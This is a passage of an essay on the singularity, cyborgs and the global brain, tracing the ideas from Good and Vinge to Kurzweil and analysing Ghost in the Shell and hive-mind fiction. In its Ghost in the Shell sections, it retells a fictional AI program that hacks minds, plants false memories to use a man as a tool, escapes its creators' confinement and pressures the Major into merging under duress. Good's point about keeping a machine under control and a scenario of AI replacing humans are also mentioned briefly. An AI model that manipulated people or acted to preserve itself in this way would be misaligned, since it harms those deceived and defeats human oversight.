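# Public fear of the singularity and popular stories of cyborgs and merged minds

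## What the singularity, the cyborg and the global brain mean

The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. A cyborg is a being whose body or brain combines living and machine parts. The global brain is the idea that people and computers linked by networks form, or will form, one thinking system. These ideas developed in essays and lectures between the 1930s and the 1990s, mostly by people with scientific training. Most of the public has instead encountered them in films and series such as *Ghost in the Shell*, where humans join with machines or merge into a larger mind.

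Commentators often attribute public fear of AI and brain implants, and sometimes government and corporate spending on them, to popular stories about cyborgs and merged minds. A few of these claims rest on experiments, but many rest on anecdote. To judge them, readers need to know what "singularity", "cyborg" and "global brain" originally meant, because the stories changed those meanings, and how researchers can distinguish influence from coincidence.

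### The cyborg

The word "cyborg" comes from space medicine. In *Cyborgs and Space*, written before anyone had been in orbit, Clynes and Kline (1960) asked how an astronaut could survive a voyage of years. They thought a sealed cabin of air was a poor answer because the traveller would be like a fish carrying a little water to live on land, in a bubble that bursts easily. They proposed instead to use drugs and devices to adapt the astronaut's body to space, as evolution had adapted animals to land.

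Clynes and Kline defined a cyborg as an "exogenously extended organizational complex functioning as an integrated homeostatic system unconsciously". In plain words, it is a body with added parts that help keep it stable without its owner having to think about it. In one of their examples, a sensor reads blood pressure, a controller compares the reading with a target suited to conditions in space, and an implanted pump releases a drug in an amount that depends on the difference. The pump already existed, and they printed a photograph of a 220-gram rat with one under its skin. Other proposals were much further off, such as a fuel cell that would split carbon dioxide and make breathing unnecessary.

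Nothing in this scheme joins a mind to a machine. Clynes and Kline wrote that an astronaut who had to keep checking the equipment would become "a slave to the machine", and they proposed the cyborg to free astronauts from such chores so they could explore and think. One passage is closer to the later films. A long voyage might make an astronaut psychotic, and a psychotic astronaut might refuse medication, so Clynes and Kline wanted people on Earth or a crewmate to be able to trigger the injection. The fear that somebody else will control an implant thus has a basis in the founding paper, which presents such control as a safety feature.

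People soon used the word "cyborg" outside spaceflight. Guinness World Records, in *First use of the word "cyborg"*, says it now refers to augmenting the human body with technology in general. By that standard, anyone with a pacemaker is a cyborg, which matters when interpreting surveys about whether people would want to become one.

### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

The British statistician Good (1965) set out the argument behind the singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent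 machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

The argument rests on the easily missed premise that improvement does not get harder faster than the machines get better at it. Suppose the first machine takes two years to design its successor and each successor takes half as long as the one before. The total of 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never exceeds four years, so an unlimited number of generations would fit within that time. (In practice, something physical would intervene, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory.) If every generation takes two years, progress continues at a steady rate. If each takes longer than the last, progress slows down. Good's definition does not determine which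 of these cases holds, and much of the later dispute has been about that question.

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist at San Diego State University, later applied the word "singularity" to Good's idea. Vinge's own list of publications, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives a January 1983 piece in the magazine *Omni* as the first appearance of this use in print. People usually cite the talk he gave ten years later at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center.

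In his talk *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". He based this mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. His main comparison was with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas humans can run through possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations even faster would outpace humans roughly as humans outpaced animals. Vinge argued that existing models of the future would stop working past that point.

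Vinge named four ways of getting there:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between humans and computers become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists improve the human intellect directly.

Only one of these is a machine separate from people. Vinge grouped the networks and the interfaces under the name "intelligence amplification" and thought they were very likely an easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. Vinge's more modest proposals included letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments and treating the Internet as a combined human and machine tool. Vinge also thought a link into the brain carrying just 100 bits per second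 would greatly help stroke patients. The most alarming proposal was to experiment on animal embryos, whose brains would grow around the electrodes.

Vinge had hoped that amplification would be the safer route, but admitted that it did not seem so. Humans carry an evolutionary history of deadly competition, and a mind built from nothing might be more benign than an enhanced person. Enhancing individuals could also produce a sinister elite. Even the egalitarian version, in which the Internet wakes up along with all mankind, can look like a nightmare, and Vinge cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers* on this point. Nine of the essay's thirty numbered references are works of fiction, two of them Vinge's own. Vinge suggested that science fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the problem, because their extrapolations kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". Science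 fiction and the idea of the singularity developed together, which complicates any attempt to trace a line from one to the other.

Vinge also described how the forecast could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Progress in chips would level off, and no machine would ever "wake up". Popular retellings seldom mention this possibility.

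### Kurzweil's merger

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil moved human beings to the centre of the forecast. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) describes the Singularity as "the culmination of the merger of our biological thinking and existence with our technology". Merging here means joining a human mind with a machine or an AI so that the two act or think as one. Only people who had declined the enhancement would see the change as a rupture in history.

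In a set of questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045 and predicted that the nonbiological intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he was writing. He explained that the name comes from physics, because people with unaided brains cannot see past the singularity, just as nobody outside a black hole can see past its event horizon.

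The 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*, keeps the date. "I'm sticking with that prediction", Kurzweil told Science Friday, an American radio programme. According to the schedule that the publisher prints with the book, AI will pass human levels by the end of the 2020s and become a superintelligence, an intelligence far above the best humans in nearly every field, during the 2030s. Kurzweil expects that by 2045 people will connect their brains directly to AI and enhance their intelligence a millionfold. They would do this through a brain-computer interface, a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. Publishers Weekly called the book a "fanciful prognosis" in its review and described the interface as adding layers of virtual neurons, housed in the cloud, to the outer part of the brain.

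Vinge and Kurzweil use "singularity" for different events. Vinge means the arrival of the first greater-than-human intelligence, whoever or whatever has it. Kurzweil's singularity comes about fifteen years after AI overtakes people, once people have merged with AI. A poll respondent who says the singularity is frightening may mean either event.

### The global brain

The oldest of these ideas began as a plan for an encyclopaedia. *World Brain* (Wells, 1938) collects lectures and articles in which the novelist H. G. Wells complained that the world's knowledge was scattered and powerless while dictators did as they pleased. He proposed a permanent institution that would gather, sort, summarise and continually revise everything known, and send the results to every school and newspaper office. It might be a network with no single site, and microfilm would give any student a copy of any document.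 Its readers and editors would stay as separate as those of any other reference work, and Wells warned against an "improvised knowledge dictatorship". Still, he wanted the institution to have enough intellectual authority "to control and direct our collective life", which a nervous reader could find threatening.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, meant the comparison with a brain far more literally. In *The Formation of the Noosphere*, he argued that humanity was growing a new layer around the planet, an envelope of thinking substance that he called the noosphere. Vidal (2021), in *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere*, dates the essay to 1947 and updates it line by line. Teilhard thought that radio and television already linked everyone in a sort of shared consciousness, and that the new electronic computers were speeding up the noosphere's thought. He saw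 it as a "Brain of brains", whose parts each think for themselves, unlike the cells of a single brain.

Teilhard de Chardin conceded that no distinct centre of superhuman consciousness had yet appeared that related to human minds as the "I" relates to brain cells. Such a centre would complete the process, perhaps after several million years. He looked forward to it and expected it to bring universal sympathy. In the same essay he writes that every day makes it "a little more impossible for us to act or think otherwise than collectively". He meant this as good news, though it could also frighten readers.

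The phrase "global brain" dates from 1982, and the Brussels researcher Francis Heylighen credits it to the British physicist Peter Russell in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2011). Heylighen sorts the idea's history into three strands: society as an organism, knowledge as a universal network (Wells belongs here), and a higher level of consciousness emerging from many minds (Teilhard and Russell). He favours a sober definition of the global brain as a metaphor for a network of people and computers that solves problems without anyone controlling it. On this view, Wikipedia comes close to the world memory Wells wanted but is still far from an active, autonomous brain.

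Heylighen is sceptical of the argument that the planet must be close to becoming conscious because it has about as many people as a brain has neurons. Proponents put the number of neurons at 10 billion, but later estimates are about ten times that, and the comparison was a coarse analogy to begin with. An older objection is political. If people are seen as cells, somebody can tell them to serve the body, and critics on the right have seen the metaphor as an excuse for totalitarian rule. Heylighen answers that a more organic society would increase individual freedom and diversity. Stories about hive minds, in which many individuals share one consciousness or will, dramatise the same dispute.

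### Four different futures

Popular accounts tend to run together four outcomes that have little in common for the people who would live through them.

In the first, AI replaces humans. Machines do the thinking and people lose their work, their power or their lives, but their minds stay human. This is Good's scenario without his condition that the machine be docile.

When a person is joined to a machine as a cyborg, the brain stays alive and in place, and the person remains a particular individual. People worry about who can read the device, who can write to it and who can afford it. Some technologists recommend joining with machines as a defence against being replaced by them.

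Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer. Unlike an implant, it raises the question of whether the copy is the same person. If the original is still alive after the copying, both could claim to be that person, and it is hard to see why destroying the original would mean that the person survives as the copy. Publishers Weekly reports that Kurzweil thinks it may one day be possible to transfer memories and personality to a digital medium.

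In the last outcome, many minds merge into one. The body may be safe, but the boundary between one person and the next disappears. Vinge thought this the strangest feature of the whole prospect. He asked what happens "when pieces of ego can be copied and merged", and suggested that ordinary notions of good and evil, which assume separate minds, might not apply.

The singularity, cyborgs and a global brain can occur in sequence, as they often do in fiction, but none requires another, so a person can want an implant and dread a hive mind without contradiction.

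As of late 2026, some of these ideas are closer to reality than others. AI has moved fastest. Current systems finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, solve long-open problems in mathematics and do a growing share of the research behind their successors, though no laboratory has announced a superintelligence. Brain implants let some paralysed people move a cursor, type or speak through a synthetic voice, which is valuable but far from Kurzweil's extra layers of cortex. Uploading remains hypothetical. Researchers have mapped the wiring of a whole fruit fly brain, which has around 140,000 neurons, but a human brain has some 86 billion, and mapping its wiring would not by itself produce a working mind. Experimenters have passed simple yes-or-no signals from one person's brain to another's, but nobody has come near a shared consciousness.

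### How to read the studies

Research on how media affect attitudes uses a few ideas that need explaining once.

A frame is a storyline that conveys to an audience what an issue is about and how to judge it. A report that a paralysed man has moved a cursor with an implant can use different frames and still be accurate in every sentence. If it presents the event as a patient regaining independence, it uses what researchers call the social progress frame, in which a technology solves problems and improves lives. A report that presents the same event as the first step towards companies reading thoughts uses the Pandora's box frame, in which the technology is out of control and leads to disaster.

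If a survey finds that people who watch more science fiction worry less about brain implants, it has found a correlation, which means that the two things vary together. Researchers often report a correlation as a number, *r*, between −1 and 1. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other, so *r* = 0.2 corresponds to 4%. The correlation doesn't show why the two go together. The films may have reassured the viewers, or people who already like technology may choose such films. It may also be that the films have no effect, and younger people both watch more of them and worry less. Researchers can adjust for age, education and other factors only if they measured them.

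Random assignment deals with this. The researchers randomly assign some participants to watch the film about implants and others to watch something else. With enough participants, the two groups will start out much alike in age, temperament and other traits, including those nobody thought to ask about. If their attitudes differ afterwards by more than chance would readily produce, whatever differed between the two viewings caused the difference. But researchers usually show one clip on one afternoon and question participants minutes later, while the claims people make about science fiction concern decades of exposure.

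Researchers usually measure the size of an effect between two groups with *d*, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual answers spread around the average. If *d* is 0.17 and the answers follow a bell curve, about 57% of the higher-scoring group lies above the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, the averages differ by about a quarter of a point. A random member of the higher-scoring group will score higher than a random member of the other group about 55% of the time. An effect this small is almost no help in predicting a single viewer's answer, but across an audience of millions it could still matter in a close vote.

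Small effects are also hard to detect. An experiment needs roughly 540 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true *d* of 0.17 at the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 100 in each, an observed 0.17 would be compatible with anything from a slight effect in the opposite direction to one of about 0.45, so a small study that finds no significant effect doesn't show that the film had none.

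## How minds merge in Ghost in the Shell, 1989 to 2026

*Ghost in the Shell* is a Japanese science fiction franchise about a cyborg police officer, Major Motoko Kusanagi, who merges with a computer program at the end of the original story. Masamune Shirow's manga began in 1989 in a magazine published by Kodansha, according to the Ghost in the Shell anime site. Mamoru Oshii adapted it as an animated film in 1995, and television series, a sequel and a Hollywood remake followed. The newest version, ten episodes by the studio Science SARU, ran from July to September 2026. Prickett (2026), in *The Ghost in the Shell*, a review of the new series' first episode, describes Oshii's film as arguably far better known than the manga.

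Only two minds merge in this story, not a whole population as in some hive-mind stories, so the audience can ask what exactly has become of one woman.

### Shells, cyberbrains and ghosts

The Major's body, or shell, is factory-made. Only her brain is organic, and it sits inside a cyberbrain. Scraps from the Loft's *Ghost in the Shell (1995)*, a plot summary and transcript of the English dub, describes this as a mechanical casing that gives the brain access to the Internet and other networks. It is in effect a permanent, two-way brain-computer interface. Members of Section 9, the Major's unit, use their cyberbrains to talk without speaking, see through other people's eyes and "dive" into other minds. Even Togusa, one of the unit's least modified members, has some brain augmentation.

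The ghost is the consciousness that inhabits the shell, and it is supposed to remain one's own. Characters treat it partly as a soul and partly as a source of hunches (the Major hears a "whisper" in hers), but instruments can also detect it. When technicians examine a runaway cyborg body with no human brain cells, they find signs of a ghost. The signal looks like a copy, but it puzzles them because copied ghosts normally degrade and this one hasn't. Lozano-Méndez (2015), in *Mamoru Oshii's Exploration of the Potentialities of Consciousness*, adds that in this fictional world each new copy also damages the original, until nobody can recover it. Uploading is therefore a poor way for people to back up their minds.

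Cyborgs don't own their hardware, so the self that the Major eventually gives up was never entirely hers. On a boat one evening, she and her partner Batou discuss what would happen if they resigned. The government would take back their bodies and augmented brains and, in the subtitled version, the memories in them. Tong's *Dis/Corporatization* calls this indentured servitude, since a cyborg would hardly survive quitting. In *Arise*, a later retelling, an organisation called 501 owns the Major's body outright.

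### The garbage collector's family

A brain connected to a network can be hacked through it. Barriers, which work like firewalls, protect the ghost, but a hacker who gets through them can rewrite the person's mind. Early in the 1995 film, somebody attacks the brain of the foreign minister's interpreter, and technicians estimate that the intruder will reach her ghost in about two hours. Section 9 traces the signal to a series of telephones along a garbage truck's route.

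The man is making the calls because his wife wants a divorce and her lawyer won't let him see his daughter. A sympathetic stranger in a bar has given him a program for breaking into his wife's mind. He tries to show his workmate a picture of his daughter, but the workmate, who has no children, won't look.

After the arrest, the police tell the man that he has lived alone in a bachelor's apartment for more than ten years and has never had a wife or child. His marriage is a "simulated experience", which somebody planted so he would hack government officials while believing he was fighting for his family. They hand him the photograph and ask who is in it. *Soul and Body in Cyborg Anime*, an academic reading of the scene, identifies it as a picture of him with a dog. When he asks whether he will get his old memories back, they tell him that nobody can fully restore them and that traces of the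 false ones may remain.

The hacker gave this man a motive instead of taking control of his hands, and relied on his real feelings for a daughter who doesn't exist. The man can't tell from the inside that anything is wrong. A gunman whom the Major arrests in the same operation is worse off, because he falsely believes that a foreign embassy commissioned him and can't remember his mother's name.

The Major sees that she could be in the same position. She tells Batou that she may have died long ago, or that there may never have been a real "me". Batou answers that she has human brain cells in her skull and that people treat her as human. She points out that nobody has ever seen their own brain. This is an old sceptical doubt, but it is a practical one in her world because she has just seen it come true for somebody else.

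Following the psychologist Robert Epstein, Tong argues that people don't store experiences as a computer stores files, and that the idea of implanting or erasing a memory wrongly assumes they do. As evidence, Epstein notes that a student who draws a dollar bill from memory draws it in much less detail than a student who can see one, however many bills both have handled. Many neuroscientists would reply that the brain must store information in some form, but Epstein's example still makes it hard to believe that anyone could implant memories of a marriage overnight.

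### The Puppet Master's case for merging

The hacker, whom the police call the Puppet Master, is a program. Section 6, a rival service in the foreign ministry, created it under the name Project 2501 to spy and to plant instructions in people's ghosts. It became self-aware while travelling through the networks. Its programmers regarded this as a bug and tried to confine it in a body. From that body, it asks Section 9 for political asylum. When an official scoffs that it is merely a program for preserving itself, it replies that DNA could be described the same way.

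The Puppet Master makes its proposal near the end of the film, when the Major, her body in pieces after a fight with a tank, dives into its mind. It considers itself a living thing because it is intelligent and knows that it exists, but it can't die or have offspring as every other living thing does. The Major points out that it can copy itself. It answers that copies would be identical, so a single virus could destroy them all. Organisms avoid this weakness by dying and leaving descendants that differ from them. The Puppet Master therefore wants to fuse with her into one new being, which will send varied offspring into the net and will one day die.

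The first half of this argument is sound biology. A single disease can destroy a field of genetically identical plants. The Major had already used the same reasoning when she explained that she recruited Togusa because a team whose members all react alike is predictable and weak.

The second half is weaker, because it isn't obvious why a program couldn't vary its copies without merging with anyone. The anime blog Moe Sucks, in *The Ghost in the Shell Ep. 10* (2026), says the worry in the 2026 series is that one outside threat could wipe out even slightly altered copies, because the whole system lacks the "fluctuations or play" that ageing and evolution require. That helps the argument a little, but Lozano-Méndez observes that Oshii's film never explains how merging would produce anything unpredictable if it, too, follows a limited set of procedures. Merging also differs from animal reproduction,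 in which parents make a third individual and usually go on living. Here two individuals become one, so variety falls until the promised offspring arrive.

A deeper problem is that the argument concerns what is good for a form of life, while the Major has to decide what is good for her. Even if lineages need death and variation, it doesn't follow that she has a reason to stop being who she is. She sees the gap and asks for a guarantee that she will still be herself. The Puppet Master says there isn't one and asks why she would want it: "Your effort to remain what you are is what limits you." This may be true, and it may even persuade her, since she has felt trapped for the whole film, but it doesn't answer her question about survival.

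### Liberation or loss

The English dub and subtitles word the Puppet Master's offer to merge with the Major differently. In the dub, the Puppet Master tells her that both of them will change but that neither has anything to lose, which can be taken to mean that neither has much worth keeping. In the subtitles that Lozano-Méndez quotes, the Puppet Master says that both will be "slightly changed", that neither will lose anything, and that afterwards it should be impossible to tell one from the other.

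Part of the Major survives the merger. Snipers from Section 6 destroy the program's body, but Batou saves her head. She wakes in a child's body, the only one he could find on the black market. Her brain is intact, she remembers the night on the boat, and she is as dry with Batou as before. Yet she tells him that she is now neither the woman known as the Major nor the program called the Puppet Master. She calls herself a newborn and walks out, remarking that the net is vast.

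If continuous memory is enough to make someone the same person, the Major is alive and has gained a great deal. But the Puppet Master also survives by that test, and one being can't be identical to both of them. The film supports two answers to this problem. One is that both died and left a child, which is close to what the Puppet Master proposed. The other is that there is no definite answer to whether the merged being is still her, and what matters is how much of her carries on.

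Lozano-Méndez sees the merger as liberation, citing how the Major behaves afterward. The audience sees her blink for the first time, and she looks around with curiosity for the first time instead of scanning the room for threats. In *Innocence*, Oshii's 2004 sequel, she tells Batou that her present self is at least "free from conflicts". The literary scholar Christopher Bolton, whose work Tong discusses, likewise sees the destruction of her body as her release from Section 9.

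Tong accepts that the plot supports Bolton's reading but thinks it hides the Major's trauma. The Major goes diving in a body so heavy that she will drown if her floats fail. She is indifferent to her own nakedness, and she pulls so hard on the tank's hatch that she tears off her own limbs. Tong takes these as signs that she has lost all sense of owning her body. On this view, "transcendence" is a flattering name for what a damaged person does when the state owns everything but her brain. The diagnosis depends on treating a flat manner as a symptom, and Oshii may only have wanted her to seem like a machine. But it raises a doubt about consent that is missing from the liberation reading. When she agrees to merge, she is dismembered, snipers are taking aim, and the program has taken over her voice. Batou, who had promised to pull the plug if she went in too deep, has lost the sound and can't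 hear what she is agreeing to.

Batou bears the plainest loss. In *Innocence*, Kusanagi returns to help him in a fight, but she has downloaded only a fraction of herself into a borrowed robot body. Lozano-Méndez stresses that they still care for each other and that both know she can't come back.

### The manga's sequels, the television series and the remake

Shirow worries much less than Oshii about how the merger changes Motoko Kusanagi. In his follow-ups to the manga, the merged Motoko lives as a digital intelligence that inhabits several robot bodies around the world at a time and keeps them synchronised as one consciousness. She has kept her personality and deals with her old colleagues almost as if nothing had happened. Lozano-Méndez finds this naive compared with Oshii's version. EBSCO's *Ghost in the Shell*, a reference entry, describes the heroine of the second manga as a composite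 of Kusanagi and the Puppet Master. The two artists differ mainly over how much such a composite would still resemble the original Kusanagi.

*Stand Alone Complex*, a television series from 2002, has no merger. Criterion Channel's *Ghost in the Shell* page describes the 26-episode first season as a crime procedural in which Section 9 pursues the Laughing Man, an elusive activist hacker. The Puppet Master never appears and the Major remains one person. Tokyo Weekender finds her "less morose" and more confident than Oshii's Major. The threat to individuality comes from imitation, as people who have never met copy the Laughing Man until it hardly matters who started it. Section 9's talking tanks are a counterexample to the Puppet Master's claim about copies, because they are identical machines that pool their memories and still develop different personalities.

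The 2017 Hollywood film, with Scarlett Johansson as the Major, reuses many of Oshii's scenes but reverses their meaning. A roboticist from Sheffield, writing in The Conversation, accuses the director, Rupert Sanders, of holding back on how this technology could change the human condition. The main evidence is the Major's line that people cling to memories "as if they define us, but what we do defines us". In the 1995 film, a man breaks down because his memories are false, and the Puppet Master says that memory makes a human being an individual. The remake keeps the man but drops the idea that memories define a person. It also offers only "veiled hints" that joining minds, or joining a mind to the Internet, might be a good thing.

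The charge is mostly fair, though the remake does include an offer to merge, which comes from a dying cyborg named Kuze and which the Major declines. Refusing is a good answer to the Puppet Master's question, and someone could make a strong film about why a person would rather stay separate, but by then the script has made the choice easy. The Major has learned that her memories are implants and has recovered her real name and her mother, so she no longer has the doubt that drives Oshii's heroine towards the merger. Mind Matters' *Ghost in the Shell, Part 2* (2023) makes a plainer complaint, that the remake hardly explains why anyone planted the false memories.

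### The 2026 series and the manga's ending

Science SARU's series returned to Shirow's manga. *The Ghost in the Shell is still haunted by the past* (Egan, 2026) called it a strict adaptation after three episodes, with some regret, and the ending supports this. The manga's last two chapters are "Brain Drain" and "Ghost Coast", according to the fan wiki on Fandom, and Bubbleblabber's *English Dub Review* gives the finale's title as "Brain Drain III + Ghost Coast + Epilogue". This time a sniper shoots the Major in the head, as she had planned, and Batou carries off her brain. Her spare body has gone mouldy, so she is in a crude robot head with a limited battery when the Puppet Master, presumed destroyed, offers to merge with her. The merged being wakes up in a male body, as in the manga, and Batou thinks he has only given Motoko a new shell.

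The series makes its additions earlier in the story. The eighth episode contains original material about the origins of the Puppet Master program, according to With Eyes East's *The Ghost in the Shell* (2026), a blog's episode-by-episode review. Scientists gawk at the program in a laboratory, it gives itself a voice without being told to, and it masters a board game by playing against copies of itself. It thus learns partly by copying itself, a method it later calls a dead end. The series also expands the garbage collector's story, spreading it over two episodes. Tokyo Weekender describes him as barely present in the manga, where he is little more than comic relief. In the series, he seems more annoyed than heartbroken when he hears that his false memories are permanent. Tokyo Weekender finds this more disturbing than his catatonic grief in the 1995 film, because it suggests a society that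 has got used to such things.

The series also restores a trial that Oshii left out. The Major has shot a young terrorist, and in court she says that more than any single life, "it is the software that is life, its potential, that has meaning". Moe Sucks quotes the speech in *The Ghost in the Shell Ep. 9* (2026) and notes that it surprises even her chief. In *Science Saru's The Ghost In The Shell Exceeded Our Expectations*, Colbert and Person use the speech to explain the ending. Person thinks the Major agrees to merge because she identifies less and less with humans. Colbert had always felt that Oshii's film did not prepare viewers for her consent.

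Other reviewers read the same episodes differently. Moe Sucks thinks Motoko accepts the merger because she is bored with everything the material world has to offer, and takes the new being's silly faces as proof that Motoko is still in there. With Eyes East finds her motives less clear than in Oshii's version and wonders whether she accepted out of "pure necessity", given the battery.

The order of events suggests a darker interpretation than any of these reviewers fully states. The Major first meets the Puppet Master in the seventh episode, makes her speech about software in the ninth and merges in the tenth. If that first contact changed how she thinks, she had already moved some way towards the program's view of life by the time she agreed. A dying battery also makes her choice less free. Science SARU gives her better reasons to agree than Oshii did, but makes it harder to be sure that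 those reasons are her own.

### Its influence on audiences

Critics and fans have written a lot about how *Ghost in the Shell* affected them. Bubbleblabber's reviewer, new to the franchise, enjoyed the finale but admitted not following all of the Puppet Master's philosophy. In Japan, hidegomi (2026) collected viewers' comments on the last episode in *ネットは広大だわ…*, including that the story is still difficult after several decades. With Eyes East doubts that the 1995 film is a foundational text for today's anime audience. These comments are a poor guide to public opinion because people who post about a finale have chosen to watch ten episodes of the show. They are also mostly about the show itself and seldom about whether people should have computers implanted in their brains.

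None of these critics or scholars compared people's beliefs about implants or merging before and after watching. Lozano-Méndez cites a 2005 survey of 586 members of the World Transhumanist Association. About 95% thought people had a right to extend their abilities with technology, and only 46% thought humans and posthumans could live together in one society. But these members were enthusiasts, and the figures aren't linked to what they had watched.

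The franchise's influence on public opinion is therefore an inference from its fame and content, and the content could push opinion either way. Viewers of the 1995 film who remember the Major walking away from a government that owned her body might warm to the idea of merging, while those who remember the man with the photograph might not want their brains connected to a network.

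## Stories of a single shared mind, from Childhood's End to Pluribus

The Major in *Ghost in the Shell* merges with one program. In a hive-mind story, the minds of a crowd, a species or a planet merge until, in the words of The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Hive Minds*, "the whole becomes dominant over the parts". These stories vary widely, mostly in what joins people, whether they agree to it, how much of each person remains, and whether the author treats the result as an ascent or a death.

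### Clarke's children and the Borg

In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953), human children evolve into part of a single mind. Aliens called the Overlords park their ships above the great cities and end war and poverty. They hide their bodies for fifty years because they look like devils. Their real job is to supervise the children's transformation. The children of the last human generation begin to dream of distant planets, then to move objects with their minds, and soon they no longer seem to notice their parents. They are becoming part of the Overmind, a vast intelligence without a body, though nobody has asked them or their parents. The adults have no more children, many kill themselves, and the last man alive describes how the children consume the Earth as they leave it.

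daviddarling.info's *hive intelligence*, an encyclopaedia entry, groups Clarke with the novelist Olaf Stapledon as a writer who saw something other than horror in the group mind. That is true of the ending as the Overmind would see it. The parents lose children who are still walking around, and Clarke gives their grief a good deal of room. He also put a notice at the front of the book disowning the opinions in it.

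The Borg of *Star Trek*, who first appeared on television in 1989, are cyborgs who capture people, fit them with implants and connect them to a collective that speaks with one voice. In a two-part story from 1990, they take Captain Picard and use what he knows to destroy a fleet from his own side. His crew get him back, and he later weeps because he could not stop himself, so he was still aware while the Borg controlled him. That is arguably worse than Clarke's version, in which the children ascend and no individual child remains to suffer.

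Seven of Nine, introduced in *Star Trek: Voyager* in 1997, was forced to join the Borg as a small child and has no adult life to return to. When Voyager's captain cuts her off from the collective, she demands to go back. The captain refuses, arguing that someone raised by the Borg can't make a free choice about them. Viewers are meant to agree, and most probably do, but the captain has overridden Seven's wishes just as the Borg did.

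### Evangelion and Lain

In *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, a 1995 Japanese series in which teenagers pilot giant machines against attackers called Angels, a committee secretly plans to dissolve the barriers between human souls and combine everyone into one being. The plan, called the Human Instrumentality Project, is based on the idea that people are incomplete on their own and hurt one another because they can never fully know one another. It comes to depend on Shinji, a fourteen-year-old pilot who is afraid of other people.

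The director, Hideaki Anno, ended the story twice. The last two television episodes take place almost entirely inside Shinji's mind, where he answers questions about why he hates himself. He eventually decides that he is allowed to exist, and the whole cast applauds. In the 1997 film *The End of Evangelion*, people see someone they love coming towards them and then burst into orange liquid. Shinji experiences a state in which nobody can reject him because nobody is separate, but he gives it up, knowing that other people will hurt him again. Anyone else who can picture themselves as a separate person may come back too, though only one other person has done so by the last scene.

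*Serial Experiments Lain* (1998) replaces the committee with a network. According to the anime site Akadot, the series opens with the suicide of a schoolgirl who is convinced that she will go on existing in digital form. Her classmates then start getting emails from her. Lain, a withdrawn girl at the same school, follows her into the Wired, the series' version of the Internet. An engineer who has moved his own mind there wants to connect everybody to it without any device, and he tells Lain that she is a program for doing so. One episode includes the argument that a networked planet will become conscious once it has as many people as a brain has neurons, the comparison that Heylighen found too coarse. Lain changes her mind when a frightened friend makes her feel her heartbeat. She separates the two worlds again and erases herself from everyone's memory.

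The literary scholar Susan Napier (2002) finds both series deeply pessimistic. *When the Machines Stop* connects the Japanese ambivalence about technology behind them with a twelve-year recession and with Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Many of the cult's young members had science or engineering degrees, and the press described them as devotees of science fiction anime. This plausibly explains the mood in which people watched the series, but it explains the origins of *Evangelion* less well, because the show was already in production when the attack happened. Both protagonists also turn down a much larger version of the merger that the Puppet Master offered the Major, which is not obviously pessimistic.

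### Communists, conformists and ants

Critics have mostly read the hive as a political system. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds that most novels about hivelike human societies treat them with disgust, often as the ultimate totalitarian state, with examples going back to David H. Keller's *The Human Termites* (1929). Hives that can recruit ordinary humans inspire particular dread. There is also a more hopeful tradition, in which evolution is heading toward a group mind.

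During the Cold War, the totalitarian state in question was usually communist. An entry on daviddarling.info describes a close parallel with communist regimes in *Invaders from Mars* (1953) and *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (1956), where emotionless copies grown in pods replace the people of a small town. Other critics have read *Body Snatchers* the opposite way, as an attack on the conformity that anti-communists were enforcing in America. The plot suits both readings because the pod people are defined only by being alike, so viewers can see in them whichever kind of conformity seems most threatening at the time. The same entry points out that in *Star Trek* the Federation, a sort of United States in space, ends up absorbing most of the other cultures.

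According to The Portalist, a science fiction site, fiction also misrepresents insects. Fictional hives obey a single queen and collapse when she dies, but real colonies of social insects have no such ruler. *Hive and Distributed Mind* (Matthews, 2023) quotes the biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson, who say that no ant carries a plan of the colony in its head and that the order comes from many separate responses. The Borg had no queen either until the 1996 film *First Contact*. Her introduction changed the threat from something like a majority that never allows dissent to something like a dictatorship.

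Matthews also observes that "collectivism" tends to suggest brainwashing and mindless conformity, although research has linked collectivist cultures to styles of reasoning that help people avoid conflict. He distinguishes stories of possession from stories of willing union. In Theodore Sturgeon's *More Than Human*, published in the same year as *Childhood's End*, a handful of gifted children "blesh", a word made from "blend" and "mesh". Each keeps a separate role, as head, arms or voice, and the last to join becomes the group's conscience. Their union bears little resemblance to Stalinism, but it also involves only a few friends, and the political reading seems to apply only to whole populations.

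### The Others

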